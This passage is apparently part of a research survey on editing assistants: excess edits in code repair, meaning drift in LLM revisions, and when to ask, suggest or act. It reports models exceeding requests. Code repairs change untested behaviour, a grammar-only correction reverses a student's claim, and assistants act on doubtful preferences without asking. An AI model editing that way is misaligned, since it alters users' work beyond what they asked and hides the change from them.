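The average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of models and settings. In one case, changing a single line was enough to fix the code, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, fixed 82.3% of the functions, but its excess of 0.299 was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

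Asking the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average excess to 0.131, which was still about two-thirds of its original level. GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The share of successful repairs also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Some large repairs are different ways to fix the bug, but in a manual check of 100 large repairs, 82.3% of those that could be judged contained unnecessary edits. More worryingly, of 530 large repairs that passed their tests, GPT-5.5 labeled 34.7% as changing the function's outputs, its side effects or how it treated its input data. These changes, which the tests missed, are the closest thing in code to meaning drift.

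Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller repairs. These are the results on kinds of bug that it had not seen in training:

| Training method | Bugs fixed | Excess | General coding score (32.6% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the smallest fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate its own smallest successful repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest successful repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
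| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Training the model to imitate the smallest fixes worked very well on familiar bugs but didn't teach it a general habit of making small repairs. Reinforcement learning came closer to teaching that habit. The reward was 0.1 minus the excess for a successful repair and −0.2 for a failed one, so a successful repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only success, the model fixed 73.5% of the bugs but still changed more code than it needed to, with an excess of 0.189.

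The same measure would work for a word swap in prose. A program can replace "customers" in the chosen places, and any difference between its output and the assistant's version is an excess change.

### How people and models revise the same text

Prose usually has no single smallest revision, so researchers compare models' revisions with people's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, March 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after getting feedback from an expert. The study had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts with the same feedback.

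The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, as measured by a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. When told to make minimal edits, the models still cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%, while students changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5%.

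One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, and deleted "perhaps" from the second.

The researchers say that models often changed an essay's conclusion, but they don't report how often. Their measurements mix meaning with style, so a formal rewrite that kept every claim could still count as a large shift. The expert feedback might also have encouraged changes beyond grammar, although the researchers found that including it made the models' revisions less alike.

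In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) also noticed that people tend to put changes that depend on each other into one edit, while models often scatter them across a sentence. Suppose an assistant changes "Customers have to sign" to "Each client has to sign". If it offers the new subject and verb as separate suggestions, a writer who accepts only the subject gets "Each client have to sign". The researchers present this as an observation and don't give a rate.

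In April 2026, researchers trained a small Llama model to make rude or unclear arguments more appropriate for a discussion by suggesting edits that a writer can accept one at a time. Each edit, applied on its own, had to keep the sentence fluent and close to its original meaning, and its pattern of added and deleted words had to resemble human editing. The reward combined the share of edits that passed all three tests with how appropriate the argument became after those edits.

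On 225 arguments, training raised the share of edits that passed all three tests from 54.3% to 66.9%. GPT-5, without this training, reached 61.8%. A version of the Llama model trained only to make arguments appropriate did so for 89.8% of them, but only 31.6% of its edits passed all three tests. The model trained on all the criteria made only 42.2% of the arguments appropriate in one round.

Three native English speakers then rated 200 individual edits from 1 to 5. In a second study, three native speakers compared revised versions of 100 arguments for overall quality:

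| Method | Similarity in meaning | Resemblance to human editing | Ranked first overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method that rewrites the argument | 3.13 | 3.97 | 1% |
| Llama before training | 4.29 | 4.42 | 8% |
| Llama after training, one round | 4.41 | 4.46 | 9% |
| Llama after training, 11 rounds | not rated | not rated | 82% |

The choice between rewriting and suggesting edits made the biggest difference to whether the meaning changed. Training helped little by comparison, and its only statistically significant gain over the untrained Llama was in fluency.

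The winning version came from 11 rounds of the model editing its own output. Individual edits stayed about as close to the sentences they changed as in the first round, but the whole argument's similarity to the original fell from 0.74 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is identical. Ziegenbein and colleagues call this meaning drift. The people ranking the arguments hadn't written them and were judging overall quality, so they had little reason to object to the drift. The original authors might have ranked them differently.

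### What the scores can miss

Embedding similarity, the measure behind several of these results, compares lists of numbers like the ones CIPHER uses to find similar documents. With a and b for the lists of two texts, the usual formula is

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Ziegenbein and colleagues accepted an edit if the similarity between the original and edited sentences was above 0.6757, a threshold they took from human edits. But some of those human edits were meant to change the meaning, so the threshold may be lenient.

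Suppose the company report says "The company may refund deposits within 30 days", and an assistant changes "may" to "must". This turns an option into an obligation, but seven of the eight words are the same and the topic hasn't changed, so the similarity would probably be far above the threshold. Edit distance doesn't help either, because it counts one changed word, as it would if "clients" replaced "customers".

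An entailment model judges whether one statement follows from another. To check that two sentences mean the same thing, it has to test both directions:

| Before | After | Does the new sentence follow from the old? | Does the old sentence follow from the new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company may refund deposits | The company must refund deposits | No | Yes, if "may" means "is allowed to" |
| Most customers renew their contracts | All customers renew their contracts | No | Yes |
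| Customers can call us | Clients can call us | Only if the words mean the same here | Only if the words mean the same here |

A tool that tested only the last column could approve both of the first two changes. The third row has the opposite problem, because an entailment model might reject the swap the writer asked for.

DELEGATE-52 compared general measures with its own scores on 9,851 edited documents. Embedding similarity and language-model judges tended to rate a document too highly when it looked like the original but contained serious errors. The best general measure, GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, had a correlation of 0.63 with the benchmark's scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among documents that were still about the same length as the original, its correlation fell to 0.47, and simple edit distance did nearly as well, at about 0.40.

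People can use context that these measures ignore, such as the company's refund policy, but they also disagree with each other. When Ziegenbein and colleagues had people rate individual edits, the agreement score was only 0.33 out of 1.

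## How can a user check an inferred rule?

Only the writer of the company report knows whether Rule A, B or C is right, so the assistant has to show them something they can judge. The options hide different mistakes:

| What the writer sees | Example | What they may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in words | "Change 'customers' to 'clients' throughout" | Whether "throughout" includes quotations |
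| Its effects | A list of every place that would change | Places missing from the list, such as the glossary entry |
| A test case | "Should this quotation change?" | A difference between rules that the case doesn't bring out |
| The rule in parts | "in the legal chapter", to keep or cross out | What crossing it out would do |
| A choice of scope | This place, this chapter or the whole report | Exceptions within the chosen scope |

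### The rule in words

A rule stated in a sentence takes a few seconds to read, and the writer can correct it as easily as any other text. But "Change 'customers' to 'clients' throughout" fits both Rule A and Rule B. A writer who assumes that nobody edits quotations would approve it with Rule B in mind, and the assistant might then apply Rule A.

A more exact sentence would fix that, but the writer still wouldn't know whether the assistant would follow it. In the image-question tests described earlier, models often named the right rule and then failed to apply it. A vague description such as "formal, no slang" is worse, because it doesn't tell the writer whether the assistant will keep "get in touch".

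If the assistant has inferred a program, it could show the user the program, but few people could read it. Le and colleagues quote an expert in Microsoft software on a program that a tool had written to extract data from text: "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." They also noticed that people who could program didn't gain much confidence from reading the inferred program, partly because they weren't sure what they wanted in cases they hadn't seen yet.

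Translating the program into English may not help much either. Le and colleagues summarize a 2015 study by Mayer and colleagues that compared three ways of choosing a program. People could give more examples, choose from candidate programs paraphrased in English, or answer questions about a case where the two best candidates disagreed. With the questions, people reached the right program much faster and felt much more confident than with either of the other methods. Those programs were probably harder to paraphrase than Rule C, so the gap might be smaller for a simple word swap.

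### The changes it would make

A preview lets the writer approve the changes instead of the rule. Under Rule A, the preview would list 28 changes, five of them in quotations or official names. Someone who reads the whole list will see the problem. But the British health service document mentioned earlier uses "virtual ward" 254 times, and few people would read a list that long carefully.

Ordinary find and replace makes people either confirm every match or replace them all at once. Miller and Marshall tested a compromise in *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (2004). Their editor grouped matches with identical features, such as capital letters, part of speech, neighboring text and position on the page. The user could select a whole group with one click or pick out single matches.

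They gave four tasks to 16 people, who each did two with the groups and two with ordinary find and replace. Participants said when they thought they had finished, and the researchers then checked the text.

| Task | Matches to change | Groups | Left an error, ordinary | Left an error, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change "M" to "Monday", but only in exam dates | 73 of 97 | 11 | 71% | 13% |
| Change "?" to an apostrophe or quotation mark where needed | 34 of 35 | 22 | 25% | 38% |
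| Change "figure\*" to "figure", except in two commands | 35 of 55 | 25 | 50% | 38% |
| Change "labor" to "labour", but not inside "elaborate" or "laboratory" | 38 of 54 | 44 | 63% | 63% |

(Each percentage comes from seven or eight people. The first row leaves out one person who ran out of time with the ordinary tool.)

Only the first row's improvement was statistically significant. There, grouping cut the number of decisions from 97 to 11 and the median time from about eight and a half minutes to three. For "labor", grouping sorted 54 matches into 44 groups, so people had almost as much to check as before. The question marks took more than twice as long with groups, because people had to read the whole sentence to choose the right mark and the list showed too little of it. A writer checking Rule B could have the same trouble with a long quotation, because the quotation marks may be several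 lines away from the word "customers".

In early versions, Miller and Marshall labeled each group with the features its members shared, such as "just before Punctuation". Users found these labels unreadable, so the final version showed only the matches. Nearly all users also wanted to select every correct match before replacing anything, instead of deciding and replacing one at a time. An assistant could list the changes for the writer to tick or untick, then apply the ticked ones together.

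Miller and Myers (2001), in *Outlier finding*, had used much the same grouping method for a different purpose, which was to highlight only the unusual matches, on the theory that these are the most likely to be mistakes. In the company report, "Customers" in the name of a trade association might stand out because of its capital letter. But a common mistake doesn't look unusual, so if half the uses of "customers" were in quotations, the technique would probably not highlight them.

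A preview also can't show a change that the rule doesn't make, such as the new glossary entry. Miller and Marshall suggest searching more loosely to catch such omissions, but the writer would then have many more possible matches to check.

### A case where the rules disagree

The assistant could ask about one well-chosen place instead of showing all of them. Asking about a "customers" in the legal chapter would not help, because Rules A, B and C all change it. In other chapters, Rules A and B both change ordinary text, but only Rule A changes quotations. The assistant can therefore tell the three rules apart with one or two questions.

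The better first question here is the one whose answers split the probability more evenly. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for Rules A, B and C, the assistant should start with the quotation. The writer will say yes half the time, which settles on Rule A, so the assistant needs 1.5 questions on average. Starting with ordinary text would take 1.8. If the writer picked the two edited places at random, the probabilities were 0.23, 0.20 and 0.57, and the assistant should start with ordinary text, which takes 1.43 questions on average, compared with 1.77 for the quotation.

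When every candidate is equally likely, a perfect yes-or-no question eliminates half of them, so

number of questions = log₂(number of candidates), rounded up.

With ten optional exceptions, 2,048 rules fitted the writer's two edits, and the assistant would need to ask 11 questions to tell them all apart. Hardly anyone would answer 11 questions about one word, even if a single question were worth the interruption. But many of those rules make the same changes, so the assistant doesn't need to distinguish between them. If the report never uses "customers" in a footnote, the assistant doesn't need to ask about footnotes.

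Le and colleagues built a version of FlashFill that asks such questions. It samples 2,000 of the programs that fit the user's examples, runs them on the rows of the spreadsheet, and groups them by what they produce. It then scores each possible question:

score = the lowest, over all possible answers, of the rank of the best program that would remain.

A question scores high when every possible answer would leave a plausible program. The software therefore skips rows where only implausible programs disagree, and it stops asking when no question scores above a set threshold.

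In tests on 457 tasks, this version stopped at a wrong program in only two and asked one to four unnecessary questions in 113 others. Compared with reading down the sheet to the first mistake, the user had fewer rows to check in only 113 tasks, the same number in 273 and more in 71. The tests appear to have been automated, with every question answered correctly.

### Multiple-choice questions

The photo or other example that best separates the candidate rules may be hard for the user to judge. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) imagine a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. Her one edited photo would also fit a rule that blurs everyone who isn't smiling, or everyone who isn't blonde. A crowd scene would separate these rules well, but Alice would have to mark each face correctly, which is slow and error-prone.

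Their system, Socrates, describes a small imaginary photo instead. It has three people with different combinations of hair color, expression and position, and Alice chooses which of them should stay unblurred. Socrates constructs each question in four steps:

1. It compares the candidate programs in pairs and looks for conditions under which they would give different results.
2. It chooses a situation that separates many pairs and is short enough to describe.
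3. It groups the programs by what they would do in that situation, and merges the groups until there are at most four of roughly equal size.
4. It finds a condition that distinguishes each group from the others, and a language model puts the question and answers into plain English.

The aim is to eliminate many candidates whichever answer the user gives:

guaranteed share eliminated = 1 − (size of the largest group / number of candidates).

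For the company report, a question about one quotation only separates Rule A from Rules B and C, so the answer may rule out just one of the three. The assistant could instead show a quotation and an ordinary sentence from the marketing chapter and ask which should change. "Both" means Rule A, "only the ordinary sentence" means Rule B, and "neither" means Rule C, so one question is enough to choose among the three. It would still need a "something else" option for a writer who wants formal wording or just the two changes already made.

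Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks involving tables, structured data and images. It found the right program every time, usually after four to six questions. In the image-editing tasks, it began with about 1,100 candidates and needed 4.1 questions on average. Older methods, which ask the user to supply the right output for a chosen input, found the right program in 76% to 86% of tasks, depending on the method and the kind of data.

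In these tests, a simulated user answered every question correctly, and the right program was always among the candidates. The perfect score therefore doesn't account for two common problems. Users sometimes make mistakes, and the program they want may not be among the candidates.

The older methods failed mostly because they checked candidate programs only on a fixed set of inputs, and programs that agreed on all of those could still differ on other inputs. This hardly matters for a one-off change to the company report, since two rules that make the same changes produce the same report, but it would matter if the assistant kept the rule for next year's edition.

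Eighteen computer science students also answered both kinds of question. They got 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions right and 64.1% of the questions that asked for an output. They took about as long on each kind (48 seconds versus 56). On structured data, the hardest material, they got only 77.8% of the multiple-choice questions right.

A wrong answer can eliminate the right program for good, so the risk of losing it grows with each question. If a task takes four questions and mistakes are independent, a student would get all four right about 61% of the time with multiple choice (0.885⁴) and 17% with the older kind of question. Socrates would probably do much worse with real users than with the simulated one. But the students were working from a description of what somebody else wanted, so a writer answering questions about their own report might make fewer mistakes.

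### Marking part of the rule

A writer who sees what is wrong with a rule may not want to correct it by giving examples. The assistant could show the rule in parts, such as "change 'customers' to 'clients'", "in the legal chapter" and "outside quotations", and let the writer keep or cross out each one. In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) built a tool for programmers that works this way and proved that examples sometimes can't convey the same correction.

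An example rules out a program only if the program gives the wrong output for it. Suppose a program does exactly what the user wants but also reverses a list and then reverses it back. Its output is always right, so no example can rule it out.

This result concerns useless steps in a program that still works. A writer who only wants the report changed has no reason to care about such steps, but might if they had to read the rule later or share it with colleagues.

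Two rules can produce the same edits in this document but different edits in others. The legal chapter has no quotations, so no example from the report can distinguish Rule C from a version that skips quotations. The writer could settle whether the rule covers quotations by adding "outside quotations" to it.

Peleg and colleagues divided 32 developers into three groups and gave them up to three programming tasks each. One group could correct the tool only with examples, another only by marking parts of the program, and the third could do both.

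| Allowed corrections | Median time per step, by task | Average number of steps, by task | Sessions with a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71 to 168 seconds | 2.5 to 4.5 | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| Marking only | 50 to 61 seconds | 10.5 to 22.1 | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Both | 54 to 96 seconds | 8.8 to 8.9 | 24 of 32 (75%) |

(The last column counts every program that did the task, including those with useless steps.)

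Marking part of the program was quicker than adding an example but took many more steps, so total time didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who could do both chose marking about two-thirds of the time. Yet people who could only mark parts ended up with a correct program least often. Peleg and colleagues suggest this was because these users saw the program run on only one example, while other users saw how it behaved in another case each time they added an example.

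The examples-only group ran into the problem the proof describes. Of their 28 correct programs, 18 differed from the intended one, often because of a step that did nothing. One participant complained that the tool "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do" (take(5) keeps only the first five items).

These results suggest showing a rule's parts and its effects together. If the writer crosses out "in the legal chapter" but keeps "outside quotations", the preview should immediately show 13 more places. If they cross out both, it should show 18, including the quoted complaint from 2019.

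### Choosing how far the rule reaches

Sometimes the user knows how widely a correction should apply and only needs a way to specify it. *ReforMe* (Khanal, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for turning scanned documents into editable text. After correcting an entry, the user can apply the correction to that segment only, to other segments of the same type (such as tables), or to the whole document. For each further segment, the tool gives a language model the original and corrected versions as an example to follow.

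Twelve people tried three tasks with ReforMe and with an ordinary chat interface. One task used a table of trees that ran over seven pages. The scan had a checkbox for dead trees, but the extracted text had lost it, so participants had to add the word "dead" to the right entries on every page. These are their average ratings for that task, out of 7:

| Rating | Chat | ReforMe | Statistically significant? |
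|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of making the same change on many pages | 2.92 | 4.83 | Yes |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.92 | 3.42 | Yes |
| How well they completed the task | 3.92 | 5.08 | No |

ReforMe clearly made the change easier to repeat, but it is less clear whether it made the result more accurate. One participant said that the task took minimal effort but that the tool had marked some entries as dead and "missed out on some other". Another said it had made the change correctly on every page. For this comparison, Khanal and colleagues collected ratings and comments but did not count missed entries. Similar places should also be easier to find in scanned tables than in ordinary prose, because tables have a regular layout.

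Participants gave high ratings to the preview of changes (5.58) and to the history, which let them return to an earlier version (6.08). A history makes mistakes easier to fix, but only if someone notices them.

In the company report, a choice between "this chapter" and "the whole report" would distinguish Rule C from the other two with one click. It can't distinguish Rule A from Rule B, because both apply to the whole report and differ only in their exceptions. An option such as "similar passages" would leave the assistant to decide what counts as similar, which is what the writer was supposed to be checking.

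### Approving without looking

These checks don't help if the writer clicks "yes" without reading. Miller and Marshall warn that when most answers are "yes", a bored or impatient user eventually stops thinking about them. They didn't measure how often that happens. But in 28 of the 63 attempts in their experiment (44%), participants, all experienced with find and replace, said they had finished when the text still contained an error. Some of these errors may have come from a poor search or a typing mistake rather than careless approval.

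In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) introduced InkSync, an early editor that shows a language model's suggestions in the document as separate edits the user can accept or dismiss. Each edit contains the original words, the replacement, and a flag if the replacement adds new information. InkSync warns the user about flagged edits and offers web searches to check them. Replacing "customers" with "clients" wouldn't normally trigger a warning, but a new glossary entry might.

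In one experiment, 35 people adapted emails about travel destinations, with six minutes for each email. GPT-4 suggested edits, and the researchers had it put subtle factual errors in about half of them. Participants rejected 23.4% of the false edits without warnings, and still rejected only 43.5% with warnings and searches. On average, they checked about two of the roughly six suggestions per email, although a check took only 44 seconds.

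It helped to have participants later review emails that others had edited, marking each piece of AI-written text as correct or incorrect. When editors had been given warnings, they and the reviewers together stopped or caught 73% of the false edits.

These figures probably overstate how many mistakes a writer would miss when checking a word swap, because anyone reading a changed quotation can see the change, whereas a false claim about Madagascar can look plausible. The participants were also short of time and had no stake in the emails. Practice may account for part of the improvement from warnings, since participants seem to have done the task without warnings first.

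The writer of the company report has a harder job in another respect, because they would be looking at 28 nearly identical changes. If they wanted Rule B, 23 of those are right, and a run of correct suggestions can make people less careful, as it did with the students who tested TRACE. Listing the five quotations and official names first would at least let the writer see them before getting bored. A multiple-choice question also has no "yes" to click out of habit, though a writer in a hurry can still pick the first answer.

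## When should the assistant ask, suggest or act?

An assistant should ask when the answer is likely to save the writer more trouble than the question causes. To work this out, it must estimate how likely each possible rule is and how much trouble each kind of mistake would cause.

Suppose that in the company report a wrong change does 5 points of harm, a question does 3 and a missed change does 1. These numbers are invented, but a changed quotation is usually worse than a leftover "customers". If the writer picked the two edited places at random, Rules A, B and C have probabilities of 0.23, 0.20 and 0.57, as calculated earlier. If the writer changed the first two places they came to, the probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

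| The assistant applies | Cost if the writer wants A | Cost if B | Cost if C | Average cost, random picks | Average cost, first two places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0 | 25 | 90 | 56.5 | 25.5 |
| Rule B | 5 | 0 | 65 | 38.4 | 15.5 |
| Rule C | 18 | 13 | 0 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

One multiple-choice question can settle which of the three rules the writer wants. At a cost of 3, asking beats every row of the table if the writer answers correctly. If the assistant can't ask, it should apply Rule C, even in the last column, where Rule C is the least likely of the three.

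Rule C does well because wrong changes are expensive. An assistant should change a place without asking only if

probability that the writer wants the change > cost of a wrong change / (cost of a wrong change + cost of a missed one).

Here the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. For ordinary text outside the legal chapter, the probability is 0.43 if the picks are random and 0.80 if they aren't, so the assistant should leave that text unchanged in both cases. A threshold of one half makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad.

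### What would change the answer

When changes are easy to undo, wrong ones are less harmful, which favors broader rules. If the writer edited the first two places they reached, Rule B becomes the best choice once the penalty for a wrong change falls below 4. If they picked the places at random, the penalty has to fall below about 0.75. If it falls to 0.25, the average total penalty for applying Rule A is only 2.8, so the assistant should apply it without asking.

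But suppose undoing a wrong change carries a penalty of 0.25 and leaving one unnoticed still carries a penalty of 5. With random picks, the writer would have to notice about nine in ten wrong changes before Rule B became better than Rule C.

Questions are less useful when the answers are unreliable. The students who tested Socrates got 11.5% of its multiple-choice questions wrong. If the writer erred as often, and was equally likely to pick either wrong option, asking and then following the answer would have an expected loss of 8.8 with random picks. That is worse than applying Rule C without asking. Asking is better only if the writer answers correctly at least about 93% of the time. In the other case, where acting without asking has an expected loss of 12.9, asking would still be well worthwhile at the students' error rate.

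The assistant can also apply Rule C and suggest the 13 ordinary places in other chapters. Suppose reading each suggestion adds 0.1 to the total, and the writer accepts all the changes they want plus one in 20 of those they don't. With random picks, the total is 4.3, which is better than applying Rule C alone but worse than asking a question the writer answers correctly. Suggesting stops being worthwhile if the writer accepts more than about one in nine unwanted changes. In the InkSync experiment, people accepted a much larger share of the subtler false edits.

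All these figures assume that the writer wanted more than the two changes they made. If we include the possibility that they wanted only those two, with random picks and the earlier prior of 0.01, the average loss from applying Rule C, the narrowest rule on the assistant's list, rises to about 29, because the assistant would make ten unwanted changes about half the time. The average loss from doing nothing would be about 8.

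### Choosing the question that saves the most

The value of information is the amount by which an answer is expected to improve the next action:

value of a question = average cost of the best action now − average cost of the best action after the answer.

The assistant should ask a question when the answer is expected to reduce the penalty from later mistakes by more than the burden of asking. Choosing the question that reduces uncertainty the most, known as maximizing information gain, can lead to a different question. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the writer will answer only one yes-or-no question. Asking about a quotation gives the most information but leaves an average penalty of 3.9 from later mistakes. Asking about ordinary text in another chapter leaves only 2.5, because it prevents more of the serious mistakes.

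Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues tested this idea in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026). Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list the user's possible intentions and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. The model then writes several questions, predicts how the user would answer each one under each intention, and estimates how good the resulting action would be. REVOIR asks the best question only if its estimated value, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the estimated value of acting immediately.

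One test involved cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. These are the results for users the methods had not seen before, all with Llama 3.1 70B, an old model:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained to ask useful questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
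| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the true preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as always asking, with a tenth of the questions. The penalty for each question was set close to zero, so REVOIR stopped because it estimated that another answer would help little. It may have stopped too soon, since it looks only one question ahead. It also needed to estimate the probability of each preference separately. A version that compared complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences without examples. An editing assistant might similarly do better to judge "skip quotations" and "only the legal chapter" separately.

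REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answer afterwards. On ambiguous factual questions, with a smaller Llama model and a generous limit on message length, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When users could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A version that maximized information gain asked 9.1 questions when its answer was final and scored slightly lower (0.54 against 0.55 out of 1).

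Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also simulated inattentive users who sometimes said things like "Just go with your best guess," and REVOIR still performed well. But a user who declines to answer does less harm than one who confidently picks the wrong option, and confident wrong answers made asking a poor choice in the company report.

Rewarding questions for how good they look can lower an assistant's success rate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. The agents' success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8% when the researchers rewarded questions whose answers made the user's real goal more probable, but fell to 13.2% when they rewarded questions that another model judged to be good.

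### Asking too much and asking too little

Simply telling a model to ask when something is unclear can produce a lot of useless questions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (November 2026), Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted three faults in conversations with a simulated user: wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. A conversation with none of these was clean. These are GPT-5.4's results on ambiguous general-knowledge questions:

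| Instructions | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 31.8% |
| Ask when something is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 24.6% |
| Detailed advice on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39.5% |

The plain instruction to ask added about three repeated questions for every wrong assumption it prevented. With this instruction, the share of clean conversations fell from 36.0% to 17.4% in a test on database queries but rose from 19.9% to 29.6% in a test on making charts. The chart requests left more details undecided, and GPT-5.4 made more wrong assumptions about them when it didn't ask.

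Dutta and colleagues developed the detailed advice from 600 conversations on the same three benchmarks, so it may help less elsewhere. The clean-conversation standard is also strict and treats all faults alike, but a writer might gladly answer the same question twice to protect a quotation.

Without such instructions, models seem more likely to ask too little. In October 2026, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied what assistants do when a known preference becomes doubtful (*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*). In one example, a user who prefers savory food starts mentioning bakeries. People chose the reply they liked best from several that handled the preference differently, and eight models wrote their own replies:

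| State of the preference | People who preferred a reply that acted on it | Model replies that mainly acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% |

When the preference was uncertain, people were almost evenly split between an open question, a check that the preference still held, and a choice of options. Offering a choice is close to suggesting an edit, so these results don't mean that people always want a question.

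Dey and colleagues distinguish overreach, where the assistant treats an unsupported assumption as fact, from over-probing, where it asks about something the user has already settled. Of the deliberately bad replies they wrote for a multiple-choice test, 28.2% were overreach and 32.3% were over-probing. These percentages don't measure how often models make either mistake.

Annotators also classified the models' own failures. When preferences were uncertain, the most common failure was not asking when the assistant should have, which made up 38.8% of failures in the paper's text and 42.7% in its table. Overreach made up 16.7% and over-probing 6.9%. About 63% of replies in these cases used an unsuitable approach, so probably roughly a quarter of all replies in these cases failed to ask and about 4% asked too much.

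When preferences were uncertain, the models chose a suitable reply from four options 82.4% of the time but wrote one only 36.9% of the time. When told explicitly which approach to take, they complied in 95% of replies. An editing assistant could therefore use a separate step to decide whether to ask, perhaps with a calculation like the one above, and then give the model a direct instruction. The conversations were about preferences in daily life, so these figures are only indirect evidence about editing.

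### When a suggestion is worth showing

An assistant might save the writer from having to ask for an edit by predicting their next request. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, November 2026) tests this with EditRecBench, which is built from real chat logs. A model sees a conversation up to the point where the assistant has produced text or code, then makes five guesses at the user's next edit request. It succeeds if any guess matches the actual request.

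The best of eight models, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded in 47% of the 1,136 cases. Always guessing the same five popular requests succeeded in 17%. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 57% of the time when the request could be worked out from the conversation, but 18% when it contained new information. For example, one user asked for an email to mention that a training session could take place in the team's Monday meeting, which hadn't come up before. The writer's change about the lost Harlow contract is similar.

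Kikuta therefore trained a second model to predict whether the five guesses would include the right one, and to hide them if that seemed unlikely. With a strict setting, this raised the success rate of the lists shown by 12 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model that made the guesses. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate rose from 47% to 62%, but the filter would hide 72% of the lists, including 63% of the successful ones. Even at 62%, most of the individual suggestions could be wrong, since a list counts as successful if one of its five guesses is right.

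A filter can also learn from what people accept. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 66,329 interactions from a large technology company to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. Its model was 97.3% accurate, or 92.2% when the data had equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The second figure is more informative, because a model can score well on uneven data by always predicting the more common outcome. On the balanced data, a general language model did no better than chance.

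The most useful predictors were the version of the code editor, which partly reflects which AI model wrote the suggestion, and the share of suggestions the developer had recently accepted. Neither predictor helps much in judging whether a particular change is right. In the company report, a similar filter might learn that the writer usually accepts suggestions and then show them Rule A with high confidence. If a writer rejected many early suggestions, the filter could also keep hiding later ones even after they became useful, because the writer would have few chances to accept any.

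People also accepted more suggestions when the tool made them less often. This fits some developers' complaints that constant suggestions broke their concentration, but the data can't show that frequency caused the rejections.

### Asking once and using the answer later

A question that isn't worth asking for one document may be worth asking if the answer also helps with the next ten. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether AI agents ask such questions. Each of 20 simulated users had hidden standing rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first did everyday tasks with the user present and could ask about anything. Later it had to act alone on tasks where a hidden rule determined the right choice.

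Eight models got only 15% to 24% of the later tasks right, compared with 82% to 97% when they were told the relevant rule. The scores were low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent would probably get wrong without the rule. But encouraging the agents to ask questions raised their scores by at most 12 points. When the researchers required a question in every session, seven of the eight models complied, but only 6% to 10% of those models' questions about standing rules uncovered a rule that mattered later.

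The agents in Wu and colleagues' study struggled mainly with knowing what to ask about. An edit makes this easier. Once the writer has changed "customers" to "clients" twice, the assistant can ask whether that is a house convention, and the answer could help with every later report. This advantage is plausible but untested, since nobody in the study edited a text.

### When a confirmed rule should expire

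A writer who confirms Rule B for this year's report hasn't confirmed it for a marketing brochure, where "customers" may be the better word. Wu and colleagues recommend letting users update and delete stored preferences. Their benchmark can't measure how long an answer stays valid, because its rules never change.

The same penalties can help an assistant decide when to check again. Suppose next year's report has 25 places that Rule B would change, and there is a 90% chance that the writer still wants it. Applying the rule without asking has an average penalty of 25 × 5 × 0.1 = 12.5, so it is better to ask, which has a penalty of 3. The assistant would need to be about 98% sure to skip the question. In an email with only three such places, the question is never worth asking, because the better of applying the rule and leaving the text alone has an average penalty of at most 2.5, whatever the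 probability.

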